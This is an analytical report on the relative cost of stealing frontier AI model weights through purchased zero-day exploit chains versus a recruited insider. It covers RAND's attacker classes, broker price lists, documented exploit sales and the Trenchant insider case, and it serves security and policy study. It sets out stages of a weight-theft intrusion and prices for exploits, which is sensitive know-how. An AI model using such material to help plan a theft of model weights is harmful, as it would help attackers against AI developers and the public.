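# What it costs an attacker to buy zero-day exploits or recruit a trusted employee to steal frontier AI model weights

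## What the attacker is buying, and how cost is counted

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the limits its maker put on it, so the weights of the most capable models, called frontier models, are an obvious target for theft. An outsider can steal them in two broad ways, by breaking in through software flaws that nobody else knows of or by getting help from someone who already has access. An attacker can pay for either, and the question is which purchase brings them closer to the weights for less money.

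Stealing the weights lets a thief skip nearly all of the expense of making a model. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Running a model costs far less, by RAND's estimate under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

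*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares a model's weights with the research know-how behind it. Stolen weights work at once, whereas know-how is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. However, someone can reveal a training method in a conversation, while a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, far too much to memorize.

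### Flaws, exploits and chains

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. An exploit is working code or a technique that uses a flaw, for instance to make a device run an attacker's commands. People in the trade often use "zero-day" for both, but the buyer wants a working exploit.

Published counts use a narrower definition. Google's yearly review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts a flaw as a zero-day only if somebody maliciously used it before a fix was public. It found 90 such flaws for 2025. That number leaves out flaws that sit unused in a government's store or that attackers used without anyone noticing, so it is a minimum for the supply and is little help in estimating the supply's actual size.

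Attackers often need an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence, because one flaw alone does not give them the access they want. Phones and web browsers, for example, confine each program to its own compartment, so an attacker who takes over one compartment still has to get out of it. Charrier and colleagues describe a chain against Android phones that combined three flaws, one each in the part of the Chrome browser that draws web pages, a software library for the graphics chip, and that chip's driver. Several of the chains that researchers discovered in 2025 needed three or more flaws. A price for "an exploit" may cover one exploit in a chain or the whole chain, which matters when comparing prices.

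The usual middleman is an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, depending on the platform. Some customers instead buy a finished service from a commercial surveillance vendor, which supplies spyware along with the exploits that install it. A buyer can therefore use an exploit chain without employing anyone who can write one. In 2025, for the first time since Google began tracking, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

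### Human sources

A human source is a person with legitimate access who knowingly or unknowingly helps an outsider obtain protected material. RAND points out that an unknowing source may be mistaken about whom they are helping, or may believe that what they do is legitimate. Motives also vary. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade after Cuba recruited her through her objections to American policy in Central America, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who said he spied purely for money.

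A volunteer is a source who offers help unasked. Volunteers cost an intelligence service much less than most sources, whom it has to find and cultivate with no guarantee of success. But an attacker who wants one particular company's weights by a particular date cannot count on a volunteer appearing.

No broker publishes prices for recruiting employees. An exploit is close to a standard good because two buyers of the same exploit chain get much the same thing. But engineers at the same company may differ completely in what they can access, what they would want in return, and whether they would immediately report the approach to the security team.

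### Neither purchase is the weights

An exploit chain gives the attacker a foothold on a particular kind of device or program, and a recruited employee gives them that person's access. In both cases the attacker still has to take further steps to steal the weights.

Zero-days can give an attacker access to an employee's phone without giving access to the model weights. According to RAND, the attackers in Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign against the Russian security company Kaspersky, used four zero-days to put spyware on employees' iPhones, even though Kaspersky takes security more seriously than most companies. An attacker who did the same to an engineer at an AI company could probably read the engineer's messages and listen through the microphone, and might learn something that helps with a login. But RAND's benchmark for even the second of its five security levels calls for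 storing the weights on servers, not on local devices such as laptops. The attacker would still have to get into the company's network, obtain permissions that reach the weights, and move a very large file out without setting off an alarm.

RAND accounted for how close an exploit brings an attacker to the weights when it asked experts how feasible various attacks were. Running code on "a random company device with no useful permissions" did not count as a success, but using the same flaw to get closer to the weights did, even if more steps remained. By that standard, an exploit's value depends on which system it compromises, which its price doesn't reflect.

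The size of the file is itself an obstacle. At an illustrative rate of ten megabits per second, one terabyte takes a little over nine days to transfer. Companies can use this to their advantage by limiting outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists such limits among the measures guarding its weights, along with two-party authorization, which requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action.

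Those measures also affect an attacker who recruits an employee. According to RAND, most work with weights does not require unrestricted access to read the whole file, so an employee who runs a model all day may be unable to copy it. At RAND's third security level, authorized staff work through software that makes copying difficult. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should be authorized. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If a company has made that cut, most of its staff would be of little use for stealing weights, even if they were willing. If it also requires a second approval, even a well-placed employee may have to enlist or deceive a colleague.

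A recent criminal case gives some idea of the gap between being inside a company and being near its weights. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that on September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company traced it to an engineer, who it says had planted it a few days earlier, and fired him. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists the charge as using, or endeavoring to use, a device to intercept oral communications. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. These are allegations, the investigation was still open, and the complaint does not say what he meant to do with any recordings. But the alleged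 conduct fits the distinction Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw, since a microphone in a meeting room can pick up know-how and, at best, facts that would help someone else go after the weights.

Attackers can also combine the two routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically use several methods together, and RAND treats human intelligence as a possible component of a larger attack. For example, a source might provide entry to a network, and the attacker could then use exploits to complete the theft. The two routes can also give an attacker much the same access. An attacker who controls an employee's work computer can get much of what that employee could have handed over, which is why RAND expects defenses against insiders to also work against intruders posing as insiders. Such an intruder lacks the employee's knowledge of how the workplace operates and physical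 access to the premises, but can do everything from another country.

### Money, time and exposure

The cost of either route has three parts: money, time and exposure. Money covers what the attacker pays a broker or a source, plus wages and equipment. Time covers the hours of skilled staff and the wait for results. The wait matters because AI companies keep replacing their models, so a source who takes two years to reach the right position will find a different model there from the one the attacker set out to steal. Exposure means discovery of the operation and the arrests, attribution, sanctions, or loss of tools or access that follow.

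A quoted price covers only the first part, and even there it can mislead. RAND uses the example of a claim that a certain kind of Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop. For a state that already has tools, staff and infrastructure, RAND argues, the relevant figure is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more operation. The state may use the same exploit many times, and each use then costs far less than the purchase price. For a newcomer, the $500,000 understates the cost because it doesn't include the people or equipment needed to use the exploit.

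The same reasoning applies to human sources, though writers on exploit prices seldom make that connection. An intelligence service that already pays case officers does not hire new ones for each target. Similarly, RAND notes that a state can prepare agents in advance and help them into sensitive jobs, so it can use people it trained long before it chose the company. Low marginal cost is therefore an advantage for states on both routes, and it does not show which route is cheaper for them.

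Exposure is harder to price. Each use of a widely useful zero-day carries some risk that a defender will notice and the maker will fix the flaw, which RAND counts as a loss to every other operation that might have relied on it. That loss can be roughly valued at the price of a replacement. Prison sentences and diplomatic quarrels are harder to convert into money, and the person punished may not be the one who ordered the operation, as when a source goes to prison and the service that recruited them loses only that source.

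An attacker can also trade one part of the cost for another, such as buying an exploit chain to save the months of finding one, or spending extra months moving slowly to stay hidden. Two operations with the same budget can therefore differ greatly in their full cost, and calling one route "cheaper" means little without specifying which part of the cost is lower.

### Five classes of attacker

A cost also means little unless we know who is paying, because a sum that would ruin a lone hacker is trivial for a large intelligence agency. RAND therefore sorted attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026. The figures are upper limits.

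| Class | RAND's label | Budget for the operation | People | Duration | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | $10,000 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Personal tools, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | $1 million | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or, for an insider, access and little else |
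| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | $10 million | 100, from several professions | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | $1 billion | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 operations are reserved for the handful of targets that the most capable states care about most. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it, but the steps between them are uneven. From OC3 to OC4 the budget grows only tenfold, but the attacker gains advantages that criminals cannot buy, such as legal cover and the ability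 to intercept communications. The 100 people at OC4 also include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, so an OC4 attacker can pursue either exploits or a trusted employee from the start.

RAND does not say whether the budgets include salaries. At OC4 the limit works out to $100,000 per person for the year, which would leave little for exploits or bribes if salaries came out of it. It is probably better to read the head count as a measure of capability and the budget as money for the specific operation, with much of the apparatus paid for from other funds.

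RAND places an insider acting alone in OC3, although a disgruntled researcher has nothing like $1 million or nine experienced colleagues. The researcher is placed there because they have access to sensitive resources, which every outside group in the first three classes lacks. RAND says it groups the lone insider with OC3's outside attackers because the two take a comparable investment to defend against, so the grouping does not show that an employee's access is worth about $1 million to an attacker. The OC3 placement also does not apply to an employee working for a foreign state. That person is one part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, and the intelligence service behind them can supply what a lone insider lacks, including exploits.

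## Three answers to which route is cheaper

Security experts rarely compare the two routes by price. Most of their public statements are about which threat is more likely or harder to stop, so readers have to infer their views on cost. Their arguments support three answers: recruiting an employee is cheaper, hacking is cheaper for an attacker already equipped for it, or it depends on the attacker. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study of model weights, gave arguments for all three in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024).

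### People are cheaper

By RAND's figures, a single zero-day can cost up to $2.5 million, and an attacker may need several. Many known spies took modest sums, volunteered or, like Ana Montes, acted out of conviction. If this is the right comparison, recruiting an employee is the cheaper route.

A recruited employee can also spare the attacker several technical steps. In the kind of intrusion Nevo described, the attacker gets code running on an employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, reaches the weights and copies them out unnoticed. Each step may require a separate vulnerability, and encryption or protective hardware may add more steps. An employee who already works on those servers has only the last steps left. Nevo made this point about researchers who decide on their own to steal a model, saying they may have less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang but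 start with much more access.

Nevo also thinks companies overestimate how many of their people they can trust. He doubts that the head of any frontier AI company has even 50 employees who they could be 98% confident would not steal the weights. If a company did have 50 such people and gave them all full access, and each independently had a 2% chance of stealing the weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). With 20 people it would be about 33%, and with ten about 18%, which is one reason some of RAND's experts wanted so few people to have access.

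Nevo chose the 98% for illustration, and employees aren't really independent of each other, since people who share a workplace may become disaffected together. A bigger problem with using this calculation to argue that recruiting an employee is cheap is that it only gives the chance that somebody among the 50 would betray the company, and an attacker still has to find out who. If one employee in 50 is willing, an attacker who approached them at random would be refused 49 times out of 50, and anyone who refused could report the approach. Finding someone to take a bribe might therefore be very expensive, even if the bribe itself is small.

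Skilled intelligence services can improve those odds. Nevo said that in practice a service will present its request as fitting the employee's existing beliefs, for example that AI should be open to everyone or that its development should slow down. Companies, he said, tend to imagine a stranger offering an employee millions to betray everything they believe in. Appealing to existing beliefs makes a willing source easier to find, though the trained officers and time it takes add to the cost. Nevo added that when someone has been compromised, some of the people around them usually suspect it, so detection depends heavily on whether they report their suspicions.

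The most direct expert support for ranking the human route first comes from a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts rated how feasible each of 44 attack methods would be for each of the five classes of attacker. Workshop participants consistently called human intelligence the highest-priority threat, and the experts rated it highly feasible even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000. Only three of the 20 had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, so the result doesn't simply reflect specialists promoting their own subject.

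However, the study was about algorithmic insights, the research know-how that people can carry in their heads, unlike weights, so its finding applies only partly to weights. A major worry among participants was that employees would give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk without realizing it. An amateur might well learn a training trick this way, which helps explain the high rating for OC1, but couldn't obtain terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added two of their seven human-intelligence methods, drawing secrets out of people in conversation and exploiting what former employees know, specifically because of insights. Bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job do apply to weights, but the source then has to get a very large file past the company's controls.

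A feasible route can also be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe candidate placement, in which an intelligence service trains its own agent to get a job at the target, as highly effective but costly.

### Hacking is cheaper for those equipped for it

The main argument for this answer is RAND's point that a state can reuse the same tools, which lowers the marginal cost of each attack. RAND made this point to explain why price estimates can understate the threat from states, and did not claim that hacking is cheaper than recruiting.

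The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, shows how many targets a single operation can reach. Attackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid an entry point in updates from SolarWinds, a software company. According to Nevo, 18,000 organizations installed it, and the attackers then chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion, including Microsoft and several US government departments. They had undetected access for about 14 months. Recruiting somebody inside each of those 200 organizations would have taken enormous effort. However, Nevo also said that a person controlled each of the 200 intrusions by hand, so the attackers saved on getting in but still had to pay for the work that followed.

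States may also obtain zero-days without buying them. Chinese regulations require any researcher or organization with a presence in China to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, which, Nevo said, hands them to its offensive hacking organizations. He guessed that China has dozens or hundreds of zero-days as a result. A capable attacker can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software makers and read new reports as they arrive. Nevo argued that a company with three layers of protection is in reasonable shape against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but in serious trouble against one with 50 or 100.

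If he is right, a broker's price is a poor guide to what China pays. These flaws still aren't free, because somebody has to turn each report into a working exploit. Some will also soon become useless, because where the software's maker has received the same report, it will be working on a fix.

Published prices may also be a poor guide because the best-known ones are for phones and browsers, whose makers spend heavily on security. Nevo called the infrastructure for machine learning "shockingly insecure" by comparison. Companies rush it to market, usually nobody audits the built-in software of graphics chips, and training tools depend on large amounts of outside code. An attacker targeting one company can study which products it uses and search for flaws in the more obscure ones, where they are more likely to find one. That could make breaking into an AI company much cheaper than breaking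 into a recent phone. But Nevo said this in August 2024, and the companies have had more than two years since then to improve.

Hackers can also do all of this from their own country, where the target country's police can't arrest them and a counterintelligence service will find it hard to turn them into double agents. A source inside the company faces both risks. Nevo said of the state groups that go after things like commercial secrets that "it's not that terrible if they get caught".

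All of this assumes that an attacker can reach the weights over a network. Some organizations keep their most sensitive systems on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any other. Attackers have got into such networks with malware that travels on USB sticks, but Nevo said that such malware is far harder to write and leaves the attacker with only occasional contact. If AI companies isolated their weights like this, hacking would cost more and an insider would become more valuable. They can't easily isolate a model they sell because, as RAND points out, customers expect to reach it online at any time. A model that a company uses only internally is easier to isolate.

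### It depends on the attacker

Both cases depend on who the attacker is. The case for hacking applies to a state that already has a large stock of tools, not to a newcomer who would have to buy everything. The case for using an insider is strongest for an attacker who already has a willing employee or officers trained to find one.

These advantages are spread unevenly across RAND's classes of attacker. Nevo expects some zero-days to be available from OC3 upwards, so a criminal group may have exploits without any ability to run spies. A disgruntled researcher, who is also in OC3, has access but may have no exploits. Bulk supplies of zero-days begin at OC4 or OC5. Candidate placement also mostly begins at those levels, and Nevo thinks few organizations would attempt it. His example was Kim Philby, whom the Soviet Union recruited as a Cambridge student and then directed toward the most sensitive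 parts of the British government. An attacker must be very patient for such a recruit to become useful. RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights, and its experts judged eight of them likely infeasible for everyone below OC4.

The cheaper route also depends on the company. Nevo described security as roughly a weakest-link game, in which the most important protection to improve is whichever one is currently worst. Recruiting an employee is better value if a company isolates its network but lets hundreds of people copy the weights, while hacking is better value if only a dozen people have access but the servers are full of unaudited software. Attackers who can afford both can look for the weaker defense or combine the two methods.

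Former US officials say China works this way. According to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China's campaign to acquire American technology combines cyber espionage and human intelligence with academic partnerships and commercial investment. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports on another House hearing, in July 2026, where Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to embed spies and researchers in American firms.

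This testimony is good evidence that China uses both routes, at least against American industry in general, but weaker evidence about cost. A state might use both because each is cheaper against different targets, because it can afford to be wasteful, or because two attempts are more likely to succeed than one. Several witnesses were also arguing that the government should do more about foreign espionage, which gave them a reason to stress how broad the threat is.

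### Where the experts agreed and split

RAND's 2024 study is the broadest survey of expert opinion on stealing weights. It interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government national security specialists, six security industry experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two insider threat specialists. They scored the feasibility of each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, commented on draft scores, and debated them in workshops. The published scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

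They generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it, but RAND reports that their opinions on human intelligence varied widely. These two findings are compatible because "insider" covers more than recruited spies. It also includes employees who steal a model out of anger or for profit, and those who misuse their access to help with a technical attack. Someone could worry about all of these people and still doubt that a foreign service could recruit a chosen engineer on demand. The consensus on insiders is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that recruiting an employee is cheaper.

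Opinions on hacking were closer together. The experts mostly agreed about familiar digital attacks but differed a lot over whether attackers have direct access to zero-days at scale, and the argument that states can hack cheaply depends on that access. They also agreed much more about attackers in OC1 to OC3 than about those in OC4 and OC5. Nevo recalled that some experts thought standard industry practices would keep out even the most capable states, while others thought that nothing physically possible would. He thinks the evidence has ruled out the first view and that the second is somewhat overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

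So the experts disagreed most on the points that matter for comparing the two routes. Secrecy is probably part of the reason. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so other experts can't check what they say. Nevo also noted that human intelligence has less of an academic community than cybersecurity, and that less of it becomes public. Professional background may also affect opinions. In the 2026 study, some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether elaborate physical protections were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. A similar divide may explain the varied opinions on human intelligence in 2024, although RAND doesn't break down those answers by professional background.

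The scores don't show which route is cheaper either. RAND asked the experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks, so the scores partly reflect cost, but nobody can separate it from the other factors. The experts also had to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, and a frontier AI company should be a harder target.

How much harder is in dispute. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminals and lone insiders but not states. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic's own risk report that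 August had treated both sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains as "out of scope". According to the same report, every other frontier developer falls short too. Anthropic therefore does not claim to have closed off either route to a capable state.

Former officials who want better security at the companies don't choose between the routes either. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has studied security practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. She called for isolating systems from outside networks, stronger controls on suppliers and tighter limits on employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The first two measures mainly hinder hackers, and the third mainly hinders insiders. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies should have to do much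 more. Her view isn't entirely independent of RAND's 2024 study, because RAND consulted her for it.

The companies' recent hiring shows that they take the human route seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, it warned investors that states or competitors might put pressure on employees and that it expected more job applicants with false identities. This doesn't mean that the companies consider people the cheaper route, since they may be catching up on a threat they neglected while building defenses against hackers. But if the new staff are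 effective, they will make recruiting a source slower, riskier and therefore more expensive.

### The facts that would decide it

Much of the disagreement depends on prices, including what exploits actually sell for and what one more intrusion costs a state that already has the people and the tools. If buyers pay far less than brokers advertise, or if the software at AI companies is as weak as Nevo thinks, the gap of millions between an exploit chain and a bribe shrinks. The 200 hand-run intrusions in SolarWinds suggest that labor may be a large part of the cost of each additional intrusion, and reusing an exploit doesn't save labor.

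The cost of a human source is uncertain for a similar reason. Court cases can reveal what a spy received, but they are less likely to reveal what the service spent on finding that person or approaching others who refused. The risk of exposure could favor either route. A state that doesn't much mind public blame for hacking might mind a great deal if the FBI arrested its source, whereas an employee acting alone risks prison without a state's protection.

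AI may be changing all of these prices. It could make flaws cheaper to find, both for attackers and for the companies trying to fix them first. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told the House committee in July 2026 that AI is also changing human-intelligence operations and how they are detected, Defense One reported.

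## What exploit chains sell for

Most public figures for exploit prices come from brokers' price lists, which run into the millions of dollars. Only a few come from documented sales, and those are mostly in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

### What brokers advertise

The highest list prices are for zero-click chains, which take over a phone without its owner tapping on anything. One-click chains, which need the owner to open a link, have lower list prices. Most of the Crowdfense and Zerodium prices below come from *Edge Under Siege* (2026), in which TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, surveyed public price lists. Crowdfense's $9 million offer comes from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and the Operation Zero range comes from journalist Kim Zetter's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*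 (2025), published in Zero Day.

| Target | Broker | List price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, zero-click chain sent by text message | Crowdfense | Up to $9 million | 2024 |
| iPhone, zero-click chain | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million | 2024 program, still listed in April 2026 |
| Android, zero-click chain | Crowdfense | Up to $5 million | Same |
| Safari on a phone, one-click chain | Crowdfense | $2.5 million to $3.5 million | Same |
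| Chrome on a phone, one-click chain | Crowdfense | $2 million to $3 million | Same |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | Crowdfense | $1.5 million | Same |
| Windows, zero-click chain | Crowdfense | $1 million | Same |
| Some mobile phone exploits | Operation Zero | $200,000 to $20 million | September 2023 |
| Android, zero-click chain that survives a restart | Zerodium | $2.5 million | 2019, historical |
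| iPhone, zero-click chain | Zerodium | $2 million | 2019, historical |

Zerodium started the practice of publishing prices. It released a list in November 2015, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. The company later raised its top iPhone offer from $1.5 million to $2 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*. By the mid-2020s, even its top offer of $2.5 million no longer attracted sellers. ForkLog, a technology news site, attributes this to better-funded rivals and to faster software updates from Apple and Google, which made exploits stop working sooner.

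One of those rivals was Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, which raised its top offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, had already raised its top offer to $20 million in 2023. SecurityWeek reported that its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, suggested then that Crowdfense and Zerodium were probably paying more than their price lists showed and hadn't updated them. Crowdfense's later increase fits that account, although Zelenyuk had an obvious interest in making his own offer seem less extreme.

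The lists seem to have changed little in 2026, but in February the US Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk and Operation Zero. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the broker had acquired at least eight tools made exclusively for the US government and its allies. A trusted employee of the company that made the tools had stolen them.

### What buyers have paid

In 2016, the FBI paid $900,000 for an exploit chain to get into a locked iPhone 5C, one of the few cases where the public knows what a government paid for a chain. The phone had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. According to 9to5Mac, Mark Dowd of the Australian firm Azimuth Security had one exploit, and his colleague David Wang added two more and wrote software to try every passcode without triggering the phone's self-erasure. Digital Trends reported that Senator Dianne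 Feinstein mentioned the price in public and that a federal judge later ruled it a national security secret.

The FBI already had the phone, so the price it paid isn't quite the price of a zero-click chain, the product at the top of the brokers' lists. Zero-click chains are so hard to build because they have to reach the device over a network.

Prices for cheaper exploits became public in 2015, when someone leaked the email archive of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) identified four purchases in the archive with known prices. Three were exploits for Adobe's Flash browser plug-in, bought for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000 from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer. The fourth was an Adobe Reader exploit, bought for $80,500 after an asking price of $100,000. Lists of past exploit sales sometimes include two larger Hacking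 Team deals, at $95,000 and about $200,000, but neither appears from the emails to have closed.

These were mostly single exploits. To escape the browser's sandbox, Hacking Team hired Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, on a one-year contract worth about $60,000 and paid him a bonus of about $20,000 when he delivered. With one of Toropov's Flash exploits included, the main parts of a working browser chain cost roughly $120,000, less than a tenth of what Crowdfense now offers for a desktop Chrome chain.

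That gap may mean less than it appears to. Flash was notoriously insecure and no longer exists, and browsers have become much harder to attack in the decade since. Sellers also treated Hacking Team as a second-rate customer. Many dealt only with governments, and one broker, VUPEN, told the company that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and weren't worth selling to its customers for $50,000. Hacking Team apparently once bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit.

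### The employee who sold eight exploits

The best-documented recent sales come from a criminal case. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits for the US government and select allies. One of the two firms that merged to form it, Azimuth, had sold the FBI its iPhone method. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Over three years he had taken at least eight "cyber-exploit components" and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The Treasury's sanctions announcement later confirmed that the broker was Operation Zero.

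In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor, approached Operation Zero and agreed to sell it one exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He made a separate contract for each tool, including one for $2 million in December 2023 and one for $500,000 in June 2025. According to court papers described in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the broker generally paid a first installment after checking that the code worked and promised more if it kept working. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

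The contracts were worth about $4 million, of which Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. For eight exploits, that averages about $500,000 promised and $160,000 received per exploit. Prices varied widely. The three contracts with known prices total $2.74 million, which leaves about $1.26 million for the other five, or roughly $250,000 each.

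*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) measures the gap between offers and sales by comparing the $160,000 average with Operation Zero's advertised $20 million. This probably exaggerates the gap. The $20 million was the top price for phone exploits, and prosecutors have never said what kind of device or program Williams's tools attacked. Trenchant sold its products both whole and in parts, so some of the eight tools may have been single links in a chain. At least one $100,000 installment was also still due when Williams confessed. The court papers do describe the $2 million contract as consistent with the broker's public offer, but almost any price would be, because the offer ranged from $200,000 to $20 million.

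The loss to Trenchant is less certain than the payments. In his plea agreement, Williams accepted a loss figure of $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had originally given that figure to FBI agents as his estimate of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, and the court ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay, Zero Day reported. Even $10 million is nearly eight times what he received. Williams had no researchers to pay, which may be part of why he could accept so little.

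In February 2026 the judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had wanted nine years in prison. He also had to give up a house in Washington, watches and jewelry.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, a precaution an AI company might well copy, and its investigation of the leak found no sign that an outsider had broken in. But Williams had "super user" access, which let him see everything on that network, and he carried the code out on a portable drive. After the FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, the company put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. He continued selling the company's tools after a subordinate lost his job over the leak.

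He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the period of the thefts, including over $775,000 in 2024, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Prosecutors attributed his conduct to a taste for luxury, while he described depression, burnout and money worries. Operation Zero may never have known his identity.

Buying exploits and recruiting an insider therefore overlap more than they appear to when priced separately. Anyone who bought these exploits from Operation Zero was buying what an insider had stolen, without having to find, assess or persuade the insider. The case is weaker evidence about stealing weights directly, because exploit code is far smaller than model weights and easier to smuggle out. Williams also offered to sell on his own initiative, so the $1.3 million doesn't include the cost of recruiting someone who hadn't considered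 selling.

### Why payments fall short of list prices

Advertised prices are maximums, which explains much of the difference. In *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Dowd, who helped the FBI, discussed Zerodium's offer of up to $2.5 million for an Android chain. A buyer would want to know which makes of phone the chain works on, whether it can identify the phone before attacking, and what happens if it misidentifies the phone. A chain that freezes the screen for five minutes is useless to a spy. The advertised price is for an exploit with no such faults, and Dowd said that almost nothing a broker sees would meet that standard.

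His example was Stagefright, a group of flaws that affected the great majority of Android phones when researchers publicized them in 2015. Some of the best public researchers worked on the flaws for a long time without producing a reliable, stealthy attack by text message, although commentators had assumed the flaws must be worth a lot of money. One attempt needed about 2,000 messages and a target who did nothing in the meantime to disturb the phone's memory. According to Dowd, raising an exploit's success rate from 70% to more than 95% on many different devices is often most of the labor.

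Payment in stages also lowers what sellers receive, because they bear part of the risk that the flaw will be fixed early. Hacking Team usually paid Toropov about half at the start and the rest over the next two months, provided that Adobe hadn't fixed the flaw. When Adobe did fix one within a month of the sale, Toropov supplied a free replacement. The broker Netragard's contract with Hacking Team likewise reduced the payments if a fix arrived early.

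Exploits sell for more when the buyer gets exclusive rights. Crowdfense's top prices are for "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", according to Security Affairs, and it values partial chains in proportion. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for one that let him sell the same exploit again. Another broker asked $105,000 for exclusive rights to a Firefox exploit and $84,000, or 20% less, without them. Buyers can't easily check that an exploit is exclusive. Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, presumably because someone had resold it. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, an Atlantic Council study of how the United States and China obtain exploits, concludes that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone.

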